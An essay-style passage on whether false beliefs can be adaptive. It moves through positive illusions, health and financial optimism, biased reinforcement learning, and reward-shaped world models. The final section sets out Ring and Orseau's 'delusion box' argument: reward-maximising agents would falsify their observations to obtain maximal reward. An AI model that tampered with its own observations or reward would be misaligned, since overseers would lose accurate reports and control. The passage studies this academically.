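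Much of their evidence concerned how common the illusions are. In one study, students working on a group task rated themselves as friendlier, warmer and more assertive than observers rated them. In gambling experiments, people thought they had more control over dice they threw themselves. People with depression were less prone to both errors, so realism seemed to be associated with unhappiness.

But unhappiness may cause the realism. Taylor and Brown themselves cite an experiment in which putting people in a bad mood made them more realistic about how much control they had. If low mood removes illusions, happy people will have more of them even if the illusions don't make them happier.

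In 1994 the psychologists Randall Colvin and Jack Block questioned both the logic and the evidence. Taylor and Brown replied in *Positive Illusions and Well Being Revisited* (1994) that their critics had concentrated on three pages about how common the illusions were, and that the argument for the illusions' benefits was in the next section. Still, surveys in which most people rate themselves above average do not show which of them are mistaken, so to learn whether mistaken people fare better, researchers need a separate measure of each person's ability.

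### A positive self-view and an inflated one

Even with that measure, a simple correlation can mislead. Suppose four people take a test of ability, rate their own ability on the same scale, and report how happy they are.

| Person | Ability | Self-view | Overrating | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80 | 80 | 0 | 8 |
| Ben | 40 | 80 | 40 | 8 |
| Cara | 80 | 40 | −40 | 4 |
| Dan | 40 | 40 | 0 | 4 |

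In this group, happiness depends only on how highly people think of themselves, so the 0.71 correlation between overrating and happiness does not show that illusions make people happy. Ann and Ben have the same self-view and are equally happy, but Ann's self-view is accurate, while Ben has less ability and overrates himself. If overrating itself made people happier, Ben would be happier than Ann.

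Humberg, Dufner and colleagues, in *Enhanced versus simply positive*, proposed a statistical test to separate the effect of rating oneself highly from the effect of overrating oneself. In *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?* (2019), they then used data from 2,823 people to compare six hypotheses. How highly people rated their reasoning and vocabulary predicted most measures of adjustment better than how much they overrated these abilities. Overrating had a few specific benefits, and there was little support for the idea that accuracy is best.

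Ben's mistake may still be useful to him. He has the same ability as Dan, who is realistic and less happy. If a high self-view causes happiness, Ben gains from having one, and he can have one only by being wrong. The comparison between Ben and Dan therefore matters more for adaptive belief than the one between Ben and Ann. But it shows a benefit only if the self-view causes the happiness, and a cheerful temperament may instead cause both Ben's happiness and his high self-view.

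*Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018) combined 299 samples totalling almost 127,000 people. Those who viewed themselves too favourably reported slightly better well-being. The average correlation was 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the differences in well-being between people. The correlation was 0.20 in the studies that compared self-ratings with test scores or other people's ratings, so real ability does not seem to explain it.

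The psychology blog Replication Index objects that people who answer every question about themselves generously will report both great talent and great happiness. To address this problem, Dufner and colleagues looked separately at studies in which other people judged the participants' well-being. The correlation fell to 0.12 but did not disappear, and it was 0.25 in six studies where mental health experts made the judgments.

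Three other studies found a correlation of −0.17 between overrating oneself and well-being, but their method alone could have produced it. They measured overrating by subtracting other people's ratings from the participant's own, and also relied on other people to judge well-being. Someone whose friends admire her will get high ratings for both leadership and happiness. Subtracting the high leadership rating from her own makes her look modest, so modest people seem happier.

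In ten studies that followed people over time, those who overrated themselves more at the start tended to have better well-being later, even after allowing for their initial well-being (a standardised effect of 0.14). This makes it less likely that happiness simply led people to overrate themselves, but a third cause, such as a supportive family, could still gradually increase both. Dufner and colleagues also found that the correlation was about as strong among people facing illness or other hardship as among everyone else, which counts against Taylor and Brown's suggestion that illusions help most when people are under threat.

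The social effects were mixed. Strangers liked people who overrated themselves, but people who knew them well liked them no more than they liked others. Those who overrated their competence and drive seemed more capable but less warm to other people. *Testing the Level of Social Desirability During Job Interview on White-Collar Profession* describes a study in which such people made a good impression at a group's first meeting and a bad one after seven weeks. A flattering self-view might therefore help someone in a job interview but cause trouble once they have the job.

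The dispute also matters for evolutionary accounts of belief, because positive illusions were McKay and Dennett's best candidates for adaptive misbelief. Wilson and Lynn (2010), in *Adaptive misbeliefs are pervasive, but the case for positive illusions is weak*, cite a study in which emotional well-being did not predict survival among patients with head and neck cancer. Where hopeful patients do live longer, some may be hopeful because their disease is milder.

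### People at risk of Huntington disease

Huntington disease damages the brain, usually from early middle age, and has no cure. A child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene that causes it, and everyone who inherits the gene eventually becomes ill. Since 1993, a blood test has been able to show definitively whether a person carries the gene. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey studied 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada who had not taken the test when they enrolled.

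At each visit, participants estimated their chance of carrying the gene, and an investigator examined them for signs of the disease without telling them the result. Untested people whom investigators judged at least 99% likely to have the disease gave an average estimate of 52%, and 11% of them said there was no chance they carried the gene. People with few symptoms, whose real risk was about 50%, gave an average estimate of about 40%. The average estimate was therefore only about 12 points higher in the group whose real risk was nearly 100%.

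Untested people also made optimistic plans. People who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they did not. Untested people mostly behaved like those who knew they did not carry it, even when their symptoms implied a risk above 90%, although there was some sign of earlier retirement in this group.

Only about 7% took the test during the ten-year study. The laboratory charges $200 to $300 for it, and counselling may double the cost. People were more likely to take it once symptoms had appeared. Oster and colleagues argue that the optimal expectations model, in which people accept worse decisions in exchange for more pleasant anticipation, explains all these facts.

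For example, suppose that being healthy is worth 1, being ill is worth 0, and making the wrong plans for either subtracts 0.5. Anticipation counts 0.4 times as much as what happens later. A woman with a 50% risk who skips the test and believes she is healthy gets 0.4 from anticipation and an average of 0.25 later, or 0.65 in total. If she takes the test, she will make the right plans but may lose her comforting belief. She can expect 0.2 from anticipation and 0.5 later, or 0.7 in total. The test is worth only 0.05 to her, so a little expense or inconvenience could put her off.

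At a risk of 75%, the same woman would gain 0.075 from the test, because planning for a healthy life has become a worse gamble. If she got nothing from anticipation, the test would be worth 0.25 at a risk of 50% and only 0.125 at 75%, since she would already be planning for illness. The increase in testing as symptoms appear therefore fits the model with anticipation better. A standard model can produce the same increase under other assumptions about the harm from wrong plans, but it cannot explain why people's estimates of their risk are so low. (Oster and colleagues depart from Brunnermeier and Parker in one respect. They let people take into account the comfort that a test would destroy, so people can have a reason to avoid even a free test.)

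Impaired awareness could also explain the low estimates, without wishful thinking. Damage to particular regions of the brain can leave patients unable to recognise their own symptoms (Klinowski and Paulsen 2013, *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*). Oster and colleagues argued against confusion as the cause, because people with mild symptoms also failed to raise their estimates and confusion should not always push estimates down. But impaired awareness would push them down, because a patient who does not notice her symptoms has no reason to think her risk has risen. This explanation is less convincing for people whose symptoms are still very mild.

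The study also does not establish that the optimists were better off. Oster and colleagues infer the benefit from people's choices, using a model that assumes people choose what is best for them. They did not compare the happiness of hopeful people with that of equally ill realists. Such a comparison would also miss the effects on their families. A man with clear symptoms who keeps planning for a long career may enjoy the hope but leave his wife and children with too little savings.

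### Optimism, work and earnings

Studies of earnings have a clearer measure of how people fare. *Curb Your Enthusiasm* (Dawson, de Meza and colleagues, 2019) used a British survey of the same people every year from 1991 to 2008. Participants said whether they expected to be better off financially in a year's time, and a year later they said whether they were. Dawson and colleagues counted people as optimists if they repeatedly expected more than they got.

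Researchers measured the optimism of 618 employees who later started businesses and 7,367 who did not. The future business owners were more optimistic on average. But once they had their own businesses, the more optimistic among them earned less. An increase of one standard deviation in optimism was associated with earning £283 less a month, or about 20%. The comparison adjusted for previous earnings as employees, education, working hours and many other differences.

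Optimists may run their businesses badly, but they could earn less than realists even if they ran them well, because they start businesses with poorer prospects. Suppose everyone can earn £2,000 a month as an employee, and people's potential business earnings are spread evenly between £1,000 and £3,000 a month. Realists start a business only if it will bring in more than £2,000, so those who do earn £2,500 on average. Optimists who overestimate their business earnings by £500 start a business whenever it will bring in more than £1,500, so those who do earn £2,250 on average.

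In this example, optimistic owners earn £250 less than realistic ones, but that difference overstates how much optimism costs the average optimist. Half of the optimists would have started a business anyway, and a quarter stay in their jobs. The remaining quarter mistakenly start a business, losing an average of £250 each, so the average loss across all optimists is £62.50. A comparison among business owners alone therefore cannot measure the effect of optimism on all optimists.

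Among people who remained employees, optimists later earned about £48 a month more, probably because of luck rather than any benefit of optimism. Someone who has an unlucky year earns less than she expected, so she looks like an optimist in the survey, and her earnings then recover. Dawson and colleagues point out that the same recovery should also raise the later earnings of optimistic business owners, which makes their lower earnings more striking.

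Some unmeasured trait, such as impulsiveness, could still explain both the optimism and the poor choice of business. Dawson and colleagues found that heavy smokers and married people who would later divorce were also more optimistic about money. They take this as a sign that they had measured a lasting trait, but it would also fit a general tendency to act rashly. Earnings also leave out any benefits to owners of being their own boss and to customers of businesses that a realist would not have opened.

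Puri and Robinson (2005), in *Optimism and Economic Choice*, measured optimism in a large American survey by comparing people's estimates of their own life expectancy with those in life tables. After allowing for age, sex, race, smoking and education, they found that optimists worked longer hours, expected to retire later, and were more likely to remarry after a divorce. They also put more of their stock market investments into individual companies.

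Some of these people may have had good reasons to expect a long life. Those whose fathers were still living were about two years more optimistic than others, and having long-lived parents is evidence that a person will live longer. Good health could lead someone both to expect a long life and to work longer hours. In a later analysis described in Duke Today (2007), Puri and Robinson separated moderate optimists from the most extreme 5%, who expected to live about 20 years longer than the tables implied. Moderate optimists tended to make sensible financial decisions, while extreme optimists had imprudent habits. Health may explain part of this difference, since good health can justify expecting a few extra years of life but would hardly justify expecting 20.

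The two measures also give different results for smokers. In the British survey, heavy smokers were too optimistic about money. In the American one, smokers were about six years less optimistic than non-smokers about how long they would live, even though the life tables already allowed for smoking. A person can be optimistic about one thing and pessimistic about another, so evidence that one optimistic belief benefits the believer does not show that others do.

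In *Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be* (2020), De Meza and Dawson used the financial forecasts of 1,601 British people over 18 years to study well-being instead of earnings. Compared with realists, the most optimistic people had 13.5% lower long-run well-being and the most pessimistic had 21.8% lower. This seems to conflict with Dufner and colleagues' finding that people with flattering beliefs about themselves tend to be happier. One difference is that people learn within a year whether a financial forecast was right, but someone who overrates their own charm may never find out. *The asymmetric effect of expectations on subjective well-being* (2015), which also analysed British survey data, found that falling short of expectations considerably reduced well-being, as Chen's model of disappointment would predict.

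Years of bad luck would make people unhappy and also make their forecasts look too hopeful. Luck cannot explain the pessimists' low well-being in the same way, because people who keep doing better than they expected should be happy. But unhappy people may make gloomy forecasts, so reverse causation is a problem here too.

### Overconfident chief executives

The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate inferred chief executives' confidence from how long they held their stock options. Companies often pay executives partly in options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price and become valuable when the share price rises. Executives generally cannot sell these options, and their salaries and reputations already depend on the company. Once the options are worth a lot, a cautious executive will therefore cash in some of them and invest the money elsewhere. One who keeps holding them probably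 expects the company to do even better.

In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), Malmendier and Tate studied large American companies. The odds of buying another company were 65% higher when the chief executive was overconfident by measures of this kind. When overconfident executives announced a purchase, their own company's shares fell by an average of about 0.9% relative to the market, compared with 0.12% for other executives.

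For a company worth $10 billion, those losses come to $90 million and $12 million. An executive who owns 1% of the shares bears only $900,000 of the larger loss. If running a bigger company raises his pay by more than that, his overconfidence has benefited him and harmed the other shareholders. The reverse can also happen. David Hirshleifer and colleagues reported in 2012 that companies with overconfident chief executives obtained more patents, at least in innovative industries. Shareholders might gain from those inventions while the executive bears more risk than is good for him because too much of his money is in one company.

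A board that wants to expand may choose a bold executive, and it might have bought the same companies under a more modest one. A long run of success could make an executive both more confident and better able to afford acquisitions. An executive who holds on to his stock options may know something good about the company that investors do not, although Malmendier and Tate found that such executives did not generally profit by waiting to exercise them.

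Studies of chief executives also leave out everyone who failed to become one. Suppose that of 100 overconfident managers, 10 reach the top and 40 lose their jobs, while of 100 realistic managers, 5 reach the top and 10 lose their jobs. Two-thirds of the chief executives will be overconfident, so a survey of them would make overconfidence look like the way to succeed. A young manager deciding how to think of herself would also need to know that the overconfident managers lost their jobs four times as often.

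## Simulations of learning agents with biased updating

Simulated agents let researchers make comparisons that are impossible with people, such as rerunning an executive's career with a more realistic person in the job. Researchers give many agents the same choices, vary only how they learn, and compare what they earn. Most of these simulations use reinforcement learning, in which agents become more likely to repeat actions that earn rewards.

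The standard problem is the bandit task, which takes its name from the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. An agent chooses repeatedly between two options that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. It keeps an estimate V of what each option pays on average, and after each result it updates the estimate by the rule

V ← V + αδ.

Here δ is the prediction error, the difference between the reward the agent received and the reward it expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. If an agent with a learning rate of 0.2 expects 0.5 and receives 1, its estimate rises to 0.6.

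Researchers model asymmetric updating with two learning rates, α₊ after positive prediction errors and α₋ after negative ones. An agent has a positivity bias if α₊ is larger, so that outcomes better than expected change its estimates more than outcomes worse than expected.

### Where a biased estimate settles

Suppose an option pays 1 with probability p and otherwise pays nothing. A payout raises the estimate by α₊(1 − V), and a failure lowers it by α₋V. The estimate stops drifting when the average rise equals the average fall:

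pα₊(1 − V) = (1 − p)α₋V.

Solving for V gives

V = pα₊ / (pα₊ + (1 − p)α₋).

If the two rates are equal, the estimate settles at the true value p. Otherwise, the estimated odds of a payout settle at the true odds multiplied by α₊/α₋, much as the farmer's wish multiplied the odds of rain. The table shows the results for an optimist, whose α₊ is four times α₋, and a pessimist with the inverse ratio.

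| True values | True gap | Optimist's estimates | Optimist's gap | Pessimist's estimates | Pessimist's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.50 and 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.06 and 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.97 and 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.69 and 0.50 | 0.19 |

All the biased estimates are wrong, but the optimist's estimates for the two poor options are further apart than an accurate agent's would be. For the two rich options, the optimist's estimates are close together because neither can go above 1, and the pessimist has the advantage.

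The size of the gap matters because agents in these simulations sometimes choose the option they rate lower. Under a common rule known as softmax, the probability of choosing the better option is

1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)),

where g is its estimated advantage and T, the temperature, sets how noisy the choices are. With a temperature of 0.1, an agent with accurate estimates picks the better option 73% of the time in either environment. The optimist picks it 87% of the time in the poor environment but only 58% of the time in the rich one.

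In *Adaptive properties of differential learning rates for positive and negative outcomes*, Cazé and van der Meer (2010) reported this reversal in simulations with the same payout probabilities, and they published a fuller analysis in 2013. Agents that learned more from gains did best when the options paid out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, and agents that learned more from losses did best with 0.8 and 0.9. The result also held when agents chose the option with the higher estimate on all but a fixed share of trials. Under that rule, the size of the gap between the estimates does not affect any single choice. But the estimates fluctuate with each payout, and a wide gap makes a run of luck less likely to reverse their order.

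Optimism can still mislead an agent in a poor environment if one option is certain. The optimist in the table would value a 40% chance of winning 1 at 0.73, and so prefer it to a guaranteed 0.5. An observer might conclude that the agent likes risk. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* describes a 2012 study by Niv and colleagues in which people who learned more from negative prediction errors tended to avoid risks, and people with the opposite pattern tended to take them. As in the economic models, the same choices could therefore come from an unusual preference or a false belief.

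### Confirmation bias when both results are visible

In some bandit experiments, participants also see what the other option would have paid. In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) found that people then learn more from good news than from bad about the option they chose, but more from bad news than from good about the one they didn't. The researchers call this confirmation bias because both patterns support the choice a person has just made, even if that person had no earlier opinion about the options.

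The corresponding model has one learning rate for evidence that supports the agent's choice and another for evidence against it. The ratio of the first rate to the second is b. If the agent nearly always chooses the better option, the bias multiplies its estimate of that option's odds of reward by b and divides its estimate of the other option's odds by b. With b = 4, the agent estimates reward probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 as 0.97 and 0.50, and probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 as 0.50 and 0.03. In both cases the estimates differ by 0.47, while the true probabilities differ by only 0.1, so this bias helps whether rewards are common or rare.

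The danger is that the agent may start by favouring the wrong option. If it keeps choosing the option worth 0.8, it will come to value it at 0.94 and the option worth 0.9 at only 0.69. It sees the results of both options every time and still prefers the worse one. For an agent that always chooses the option it rates higher, such a mistake can sustain itself when

b > √(odds of the better option / odds of the worse option).

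The odds of a payout are 9 to 1 for the better option here and 4 to 1 for the worse one, so a bias above 1.5 is enough to trap the agent. If the options paid out with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the bias would have to exceed 9. A moderately biased agent therefore gets stuck only when the options are fairly similar, which limits how much it loses on each choice. A long run of luck may free the agent.

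Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, derived this condition and tested the model in simulations with 45 pairs of payout probabilities, 361 combinations of learning rates, and tasks of 4 to 1,024 choices. The probabilities stayed the same in some tasks and swapped between the options or drifted in others.

When choices were noisy, agents with a confirmation bias earned more than the best unbiased agents in all but the shortest tasks. The advantage was greatest at moderate levels of noise. It disappeared when agents chose almost at random, because their estimates then hardly affected their choices. No bias gave a significant advantage when agents always chose the option they rated higher.

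In one example, the two options paid out with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35. Agents with a moderate bias came to value the better option at about 0.8 and chose it more often than agents with accurate estimates. Agents with a severe bias did worse on average because some became stuck on the worse option. However, when Lefebvre and colleagues modelled how long each choice took, even severe bias could increase earnings per minute. Larger gaps between the options' estimated values led to faster decisions, so agents spent less time on each mistake and could try again sooner. Lefebvre and colleagues note that this benefit may depend on rewards being larger than penalties.

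In *CM-DQN* (Shen and Feng, 2024), a similar bias appeared to help a neural network learn to land a simulated spacecraft. Shen and Feng introduced the bias by partly undoing each update that followed a negative prediction error. They tested each version with only one random seed, so the difference might have been luck.

### Does the agent need a false belief?

Lefebvre and colleagues accept that an unbiased agent could perform as well as a biased one if its choices were less noisy. In the softmax rule, halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the estimated gap. The false belief makes up for a flaw in how the agent acts, as it did for the animal that could not adjust its threshold for jumping away from snakes.

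Lefebvre and colleagues argue that people may be unable to remove this noise. Participants in bandit tasks choose inconsistently even when they can see the results of both options and have no need to explore. But the researchers who reported this attributed it to errors in learning, not in choosing. Lefebvre and colleagues expect confirmation bias to be much less useful against learning errors, which disturb the estimates themselves. The simulations assume that the noise arises in choosing, so their case for a useful false belief depends on whether human inconsistency arises there too.

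The best bias also depends on the task. At temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the most successful agents in the stable tasks had bias ratios of 3, 6 and 7 respectively. A real learner would have to settle on a ratio without knowing which task it faced. Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that people's average ratio is about 3, which would help in many noisy tasks but harm learners where choices are precise and payouts change. They suggest that our ancestors often had to decide quickly, and so noisily, which could have favoured a strong bias. This is plausible, but the simulations do not test it.

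### Groups of biased learners

People can learn about options they did not choose by watching others. In *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk (2024) simulated groups of 1 to 20 agents that could see one another's choices and rewards. Each agent gave more weight to results that supported its own latest choice, whether those results were its own or another agent's.

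Bergerot and colleagues compared unbiased agents with agents whose bias ratio was 3, in environments where the two options gave rewards with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.9 and 0.7. Biased agents earned more in most conditions, and their advantage grew with group size. They had no advantage when alone in the 0.6/0.4 environment or in groups of fewer than four in the 0.9/0.7 environment.

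Agents in small groups in the rich environment had the same problem as the optimist in the first example. With few others to watch, they learned mostly from their own choices, so they overvalued both options and could hardly tell them apart. Agents in larger groups got more bad news about the option they had not chosen, which again widened the gap between their estimates of the two options.

Bergerot and colleagues also ran longer simulations of 1,000 choices in the rich environment. By the end, agents had the following average chances of choosing the better option.

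| Bias ratio | Groups of two | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 85% | 84% |
| 3 | Not listed here | 95% |
| 9 | 69% | 87% |

A strong bias harmed pairs much more than groups of five. In the rich and middle environments, strongly biased pairs also tended to polarise. One agent learned to favour the better option, while the other favoured the worse one or chose almost at random. Polarisation was rare in groups of five and disappeared when agents explored more. Across the conditions that Bergerot and colleagues studied in detail, a bias ratio between 2 and 3 generally worked best, although stronger biases did no harm in the poor environment.

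These agents could see the exact reward from every other agent's choices, which people in political disputes usually cannot. A voter like Joshi's Susan knows what her neighbours think about climate policy but not how well each policy would have worked. The simulations are a better model of people choosing between two neighbouring ice cream shops, an example that Bergerot and colleagues use.

### Bias or a habit of repeating choices

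A person who keeps choosing an option after it disappoints them may be giving too little weight to the bad outcomes, or may just be in the habit of choosing it. Researchers call such habits perseveration and model them by adding a term to the choice rule that favours recent choices regardless of their outcomes. Suppose an agent correctly values two options equally, but habit favours the first as much as a 0.1 difference in estimated value would. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent will choose the first option 73% of the time, as often as an agent without the habit that falsely believes the first option is better by 0.1.

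The habit does not require a false belief, so it is a rival explanation to positivity bias. A review of nine human datasets found evidence of both. In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024) asked which of the two would evolve.

Hoxha and colleagues began each simulation with 1,000 agents that had random learning rates, noise levels and habits. The agents made 160 choices and saw only the results of the options they chose. The 5% that chose the better option least often left no descendants, while the top 5% left two each. The researchers repeated this for 200 generations and ran each simulation 100 times. The table shows the share of runs in which the average agent ended up with each tendency. In a reversal, the two options swap payout probabilities.

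| Environment | Positivity bias | Habit of repeating choices |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: 0.95 and 0.05 | 100% | 84% |
| Hard: 0.55 and 0.45 | 100% | 0% |
| Poor: 0.55 and 0.05 | 100% | 52% |
| Rich: 0.95 and 0.45 | 36% | 80% |
| 1 reversal | 100% | 0% |
| 7 reversals | 96% | 0% |
| 31 reversals | 0% | 0% |

Positivity bias evolved much more reliably than repetition. Repeating a choice helps only once an agent has found the better option, and it becomes harmful if that option then becomes the worse one. In environments with reversals, agents evolved the opposite habit of switching after a while. The results for repetition were also inconsistent. In an environment with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which Hoxha and colleagues simulated twice, a habit of repeating choices evolved in 52% of runs the first time and 36% the second.

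When reversals were frequent, agents evolved to learn more from bad news, because a disappointment was often the first sign that the better and worse options had swapped. *Learning environment-specific learning rates* reports a similar pattern in simulations, where agents did better with a low learning rate for negative prediction errors in stable environments and a higher one in changing environments.

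These simulations partly answer the objection that agents should reduce their noise instead of distorting their estimates. Positivity bias still emerged even though the level of noise could also evolve, within limits. But agents that see only their own results need to try both options sometimes, so some noise is useful to them. The agents also could not evolve a learning rate that fell with experience, which might have made the bias unnecessary.

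### An unbiased learner that looks biased

A falling learning rate also raises doubts about the human evidence. Researchers usually measure people's biases by finding the constant learning rates that best explain their choices. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, shows that this method can make an unbiased agent look biased.

The agent in question uses Bayesian updating and begins by treating every payout probability as equally likely. After s payouts in n observations of an option, its estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The next observation changes this estimate in the same way as the rule V ← V + αδ with a learning rate of

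α = 1 / (n + 3).

The rate is the same for good and bad news, but it falls from 1/3 to 1/4, then to 1/5, and so on. This makes sense because a single result should matter less to someone who has already seen many.

For example, an agent that has seen one payout in one observation has an estimate of 0.67, and a failure lowers it to 0.50. An agent that has seen 15 payouts in 20 observations has an estimate of 0.73, and a failure lowers it only to 0.70. With a constant learning rate of 0.2, the same failure would lower the second agent's estimate to 0.58.

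Late in the task, the Bayesian agent therefore tends to stay with its preferred option after a failure. A model with constant learning rates can reproduce this behaviour by giving little weight to failures of the chosen option, which looks like positivity bias. The agent gives equally little weight to late successes, but this is harder to detect from its choices because a success would not have made it switch. When Godara fitted the usual model to simulated Bayesian agents that saw the results of both options, the learning rates showed both positivity and confirmation bias.

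Godara then reanalysed the human data from Palminteri and colleagues' 2017 study. The model with confirmation bias fitted people's choices more closely than the Bayesian model, but it has three adjustable parameters and the Bayesian model has one. On a standard score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the Bayesian model averaged 22.1, the biased model 23.3, and an unbiased model with a constant learning rate 24.6.

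The Bayesian model wins narrowly. The biased model's closer fit improved its score by 5.2 points, but the penalty for its two extra parameters was 6.4. The penalty grows slowly with the number of choices, so if the biased model kept the same advantage per choice, it would win with twice as much data. Godara suggests that people may have both a falling learning rate and a smaller bias than earlier studies reported, and does not conclude that they are Bayesian.

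Godara also suggests that confirmation bias did so well in simulations because learning rates were constant. This is less convincing, because Lefebvre and colleagues included an unbiased agent with a falling learning rate. The unbiased agent earned about 0.2% more than the biased agent when choices were free of noise, but the biased agent earned 1.6% to 5.5% more when they were noisy. The comparison somewhat favoured the biased agent, since they chose its best learning rates for each level of noise. Still, it shows that a falling learning rate does not remove the benefit of exaggerating differences when choices are unreliable.

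A new experiment could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose two options both pay out half the time. A Bayesian agent will end up valuing each at about 0.5, while an agent with a bias ratio of 4 will value its usual choice at about 0.8. Godara proposes introducing a third option valued in between, such as 0.65. After learning about it separately, the Bayesian agent should prefer the new option and the biased agent should prefer its usual choice.

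An agent that learned about the new option by choosing it during training might overvalue it too. One solution would be to let a computer make the choices. In a 2020 experiment by Valérian Chambon and colleagues, people learned more from good results than from bad ones when they chose for themselves, but not when a computer chose for them.

### From simulated agents to people

If people have a positivity bias because it is useful, we might expect it to change with the environment. When people see only the results of their own choices, optimism should help where rewards are rare, and pessimism where they are common. But Lefebvre and colleagues cite two studies in which people's learning rates were similar in both environments. Either the bias is a fixed default that evolved for typical conditions, or its benefits in these tasks do not explain it.

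In *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards*, Pulcu and Browning varied how quickly the pattern of good and bad outcomes changed, and participants learned more from whichever kind was more informative. Learning more from one kind of outcome may therefore be a sensible response to how informative it is, and need not reflect a preference for good news.

A single pair of learning rates may also be too simple to describe a brain. *DROP* (Kobayashi, 2024) describes evidence that some dopamine neurons respond to prediction errors optimistically and others pessimistically. Suppose three groups of neurons have bias ratios of one quarter, 1 and 4. For an option that pays out half the time, their estimates would settle at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Together, these estimates could represent both the average payout and how much payouts vary, so the brain's overall estimate need not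 be biased even if some groups' estimates are.

It is also unclear whether the estimate V is a belief in the ordinary sense. A gambler might keep returning to a favourite machine as if it paid out 80% of the time, yet say 50% when offered money for an accurate answer. Simulations measure only choices and earnings, so they cannot distinguish this gambler from one who sincerely expects to win. Experimenters could do so with Frankish's test, by paying people for accurate estimates of the payout probabilities during the task.

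## Formal results on agents whose world model is shaped by reward

In the bandit simulations, biased learning rates distorted an agent's estimates of each option's reward. Agents with more complex tasks also need a world model, an internal representation of how their environment responds to their actions. If reward trains both the world model and the choice of actions, an agent may learn to perceive what is pleasant, whether or not it is accurate.

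### The lion problem

*Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post by Scott Alexander (2022), illustrates the danger. Someone who visits lion country and gets mauled should become less likely to go back, and ordinary reinforcement learning has this effect. But recognising a lion is also unpleasant, because it means running away in terror. If reward trained the visual cortex in the same way, people would learn not to recognise lions and would get eaten.

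Some of Alexander's readers, whose replies he collected in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, objected that being eaten is much worse than being frightened, so an agent that maximises its total reward would learn to see lions. This is right only if overlooking a lion does enough harm on average. Suppose that recognising a lion always allows an escape but reduces reward by 10 through fear, and that a mauling reduces it by 100. The agent does better to see lions if one in five of those it overlooks attacks, because the average loss from overlooking one is then 20, but not if only one in twenty attacks, because the average loss is then 5.

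Alexander replies with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but won't sell until he retires. A green arrow makes him feel rich and a red one makes him feel poor, and nothing he does depends on reading the arrow correctly. Yet he never starts to see red arrows as green. Alexander suspects that the brain protects perception from reward, though he concedes that misreading arrows might be impossible to learn without damaging the rest of a person's vision.

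Designers of artificial agents can build in this protection by training the two parts separately. Training adjusts the world model according to how far its prediction of the next observation was from what the agent then observed. (In the bandit simulations, the prediction errors were about reward.) Reward adjusts only the part that chooses actions. If such an agent overlooks a lion, it will wrongly predict an empty clearing a moment later, and training will use that error to correct the model, however frightening the lion is.

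### How reward gets back in

Separate training does not fully protect the model from reward, because the agent's actions determine what the model learns from. Alexander imagines a yellowish blob at the edge of someone's vision. Turning to look is an action, so reward can discourage it. He thinks most people would look, but many put off checking their finances when they suspect they are behind on their taxes. An artificial agent could have the same problem. If its model gives letters from the tax office a 30% chance of containing bad news when the true figure is 60%, opening them would correct the model. But an agent that has learned to avoid official letters doesn't open them, so its model stays wrong even though reward never adjusted it.

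In one of the comments Alexander collected, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests why people look at a lion but avoid opening a letter. He thinks a brain region involved in visual attention has its own reward signal, which is high when something scary or exciting is happening, while deciding to open an email depends on the main reward signal, which is high when life is going well. Another reader proposes that evolution made a possible lion more frightening than a definite one, so that looking brings relief. Both ideas are speculative, but an engineer could copy either by rewarding an agent for checking.

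People also choose what to think about, how closely to examine an unwelcome argument, and whether to make excuses. Alexander suggests that reward can train some of the brain systems people use to think about unfamiliar subjects such as taxes and politics. Motivated reasoning would then be a side effect of ordinary learning. This is compatible with Trivers's theory, which explains why self-deception might be useful but not how a brain could produce it.

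A model that learns only to predict, with no reward to bias it, can also go wrong when someone uses it to act. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The model watches an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so it correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. If the model then has to choose a box itself, it treats its own choice the same way and becomes certain of winning, though its chance is one half. The solution is for the agent not to count its own choices as evidence about what it did not know when it made them.

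### Agents that falsify their own observations

An agent with a perfectly good world model might still prefer false observations. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and its environment and alters what the agent observes in any way the agent chooses. Their agents are based on AIXI, a theoretical ideal that considers every environment a computer program could generate and plans perfectly, but that no real computer could run. They compare four agents with different aims:

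- A reinforcement-learning agent maximises the reward it receives.
- A goal-seeking agent tries to reach a goal quickly, and its observations determine whether it has succeeded.
- A prediction-seeking agent maximises the number of observations it predicts correctly.
- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can.

Ring and Orseau argue that the first three would use the box. The reinforcement-learning agent can program it to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the agent's credence that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Trying to use the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

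P > 1 / (2 − r).

If r is 0.5, a credence above two-thirds is enough.

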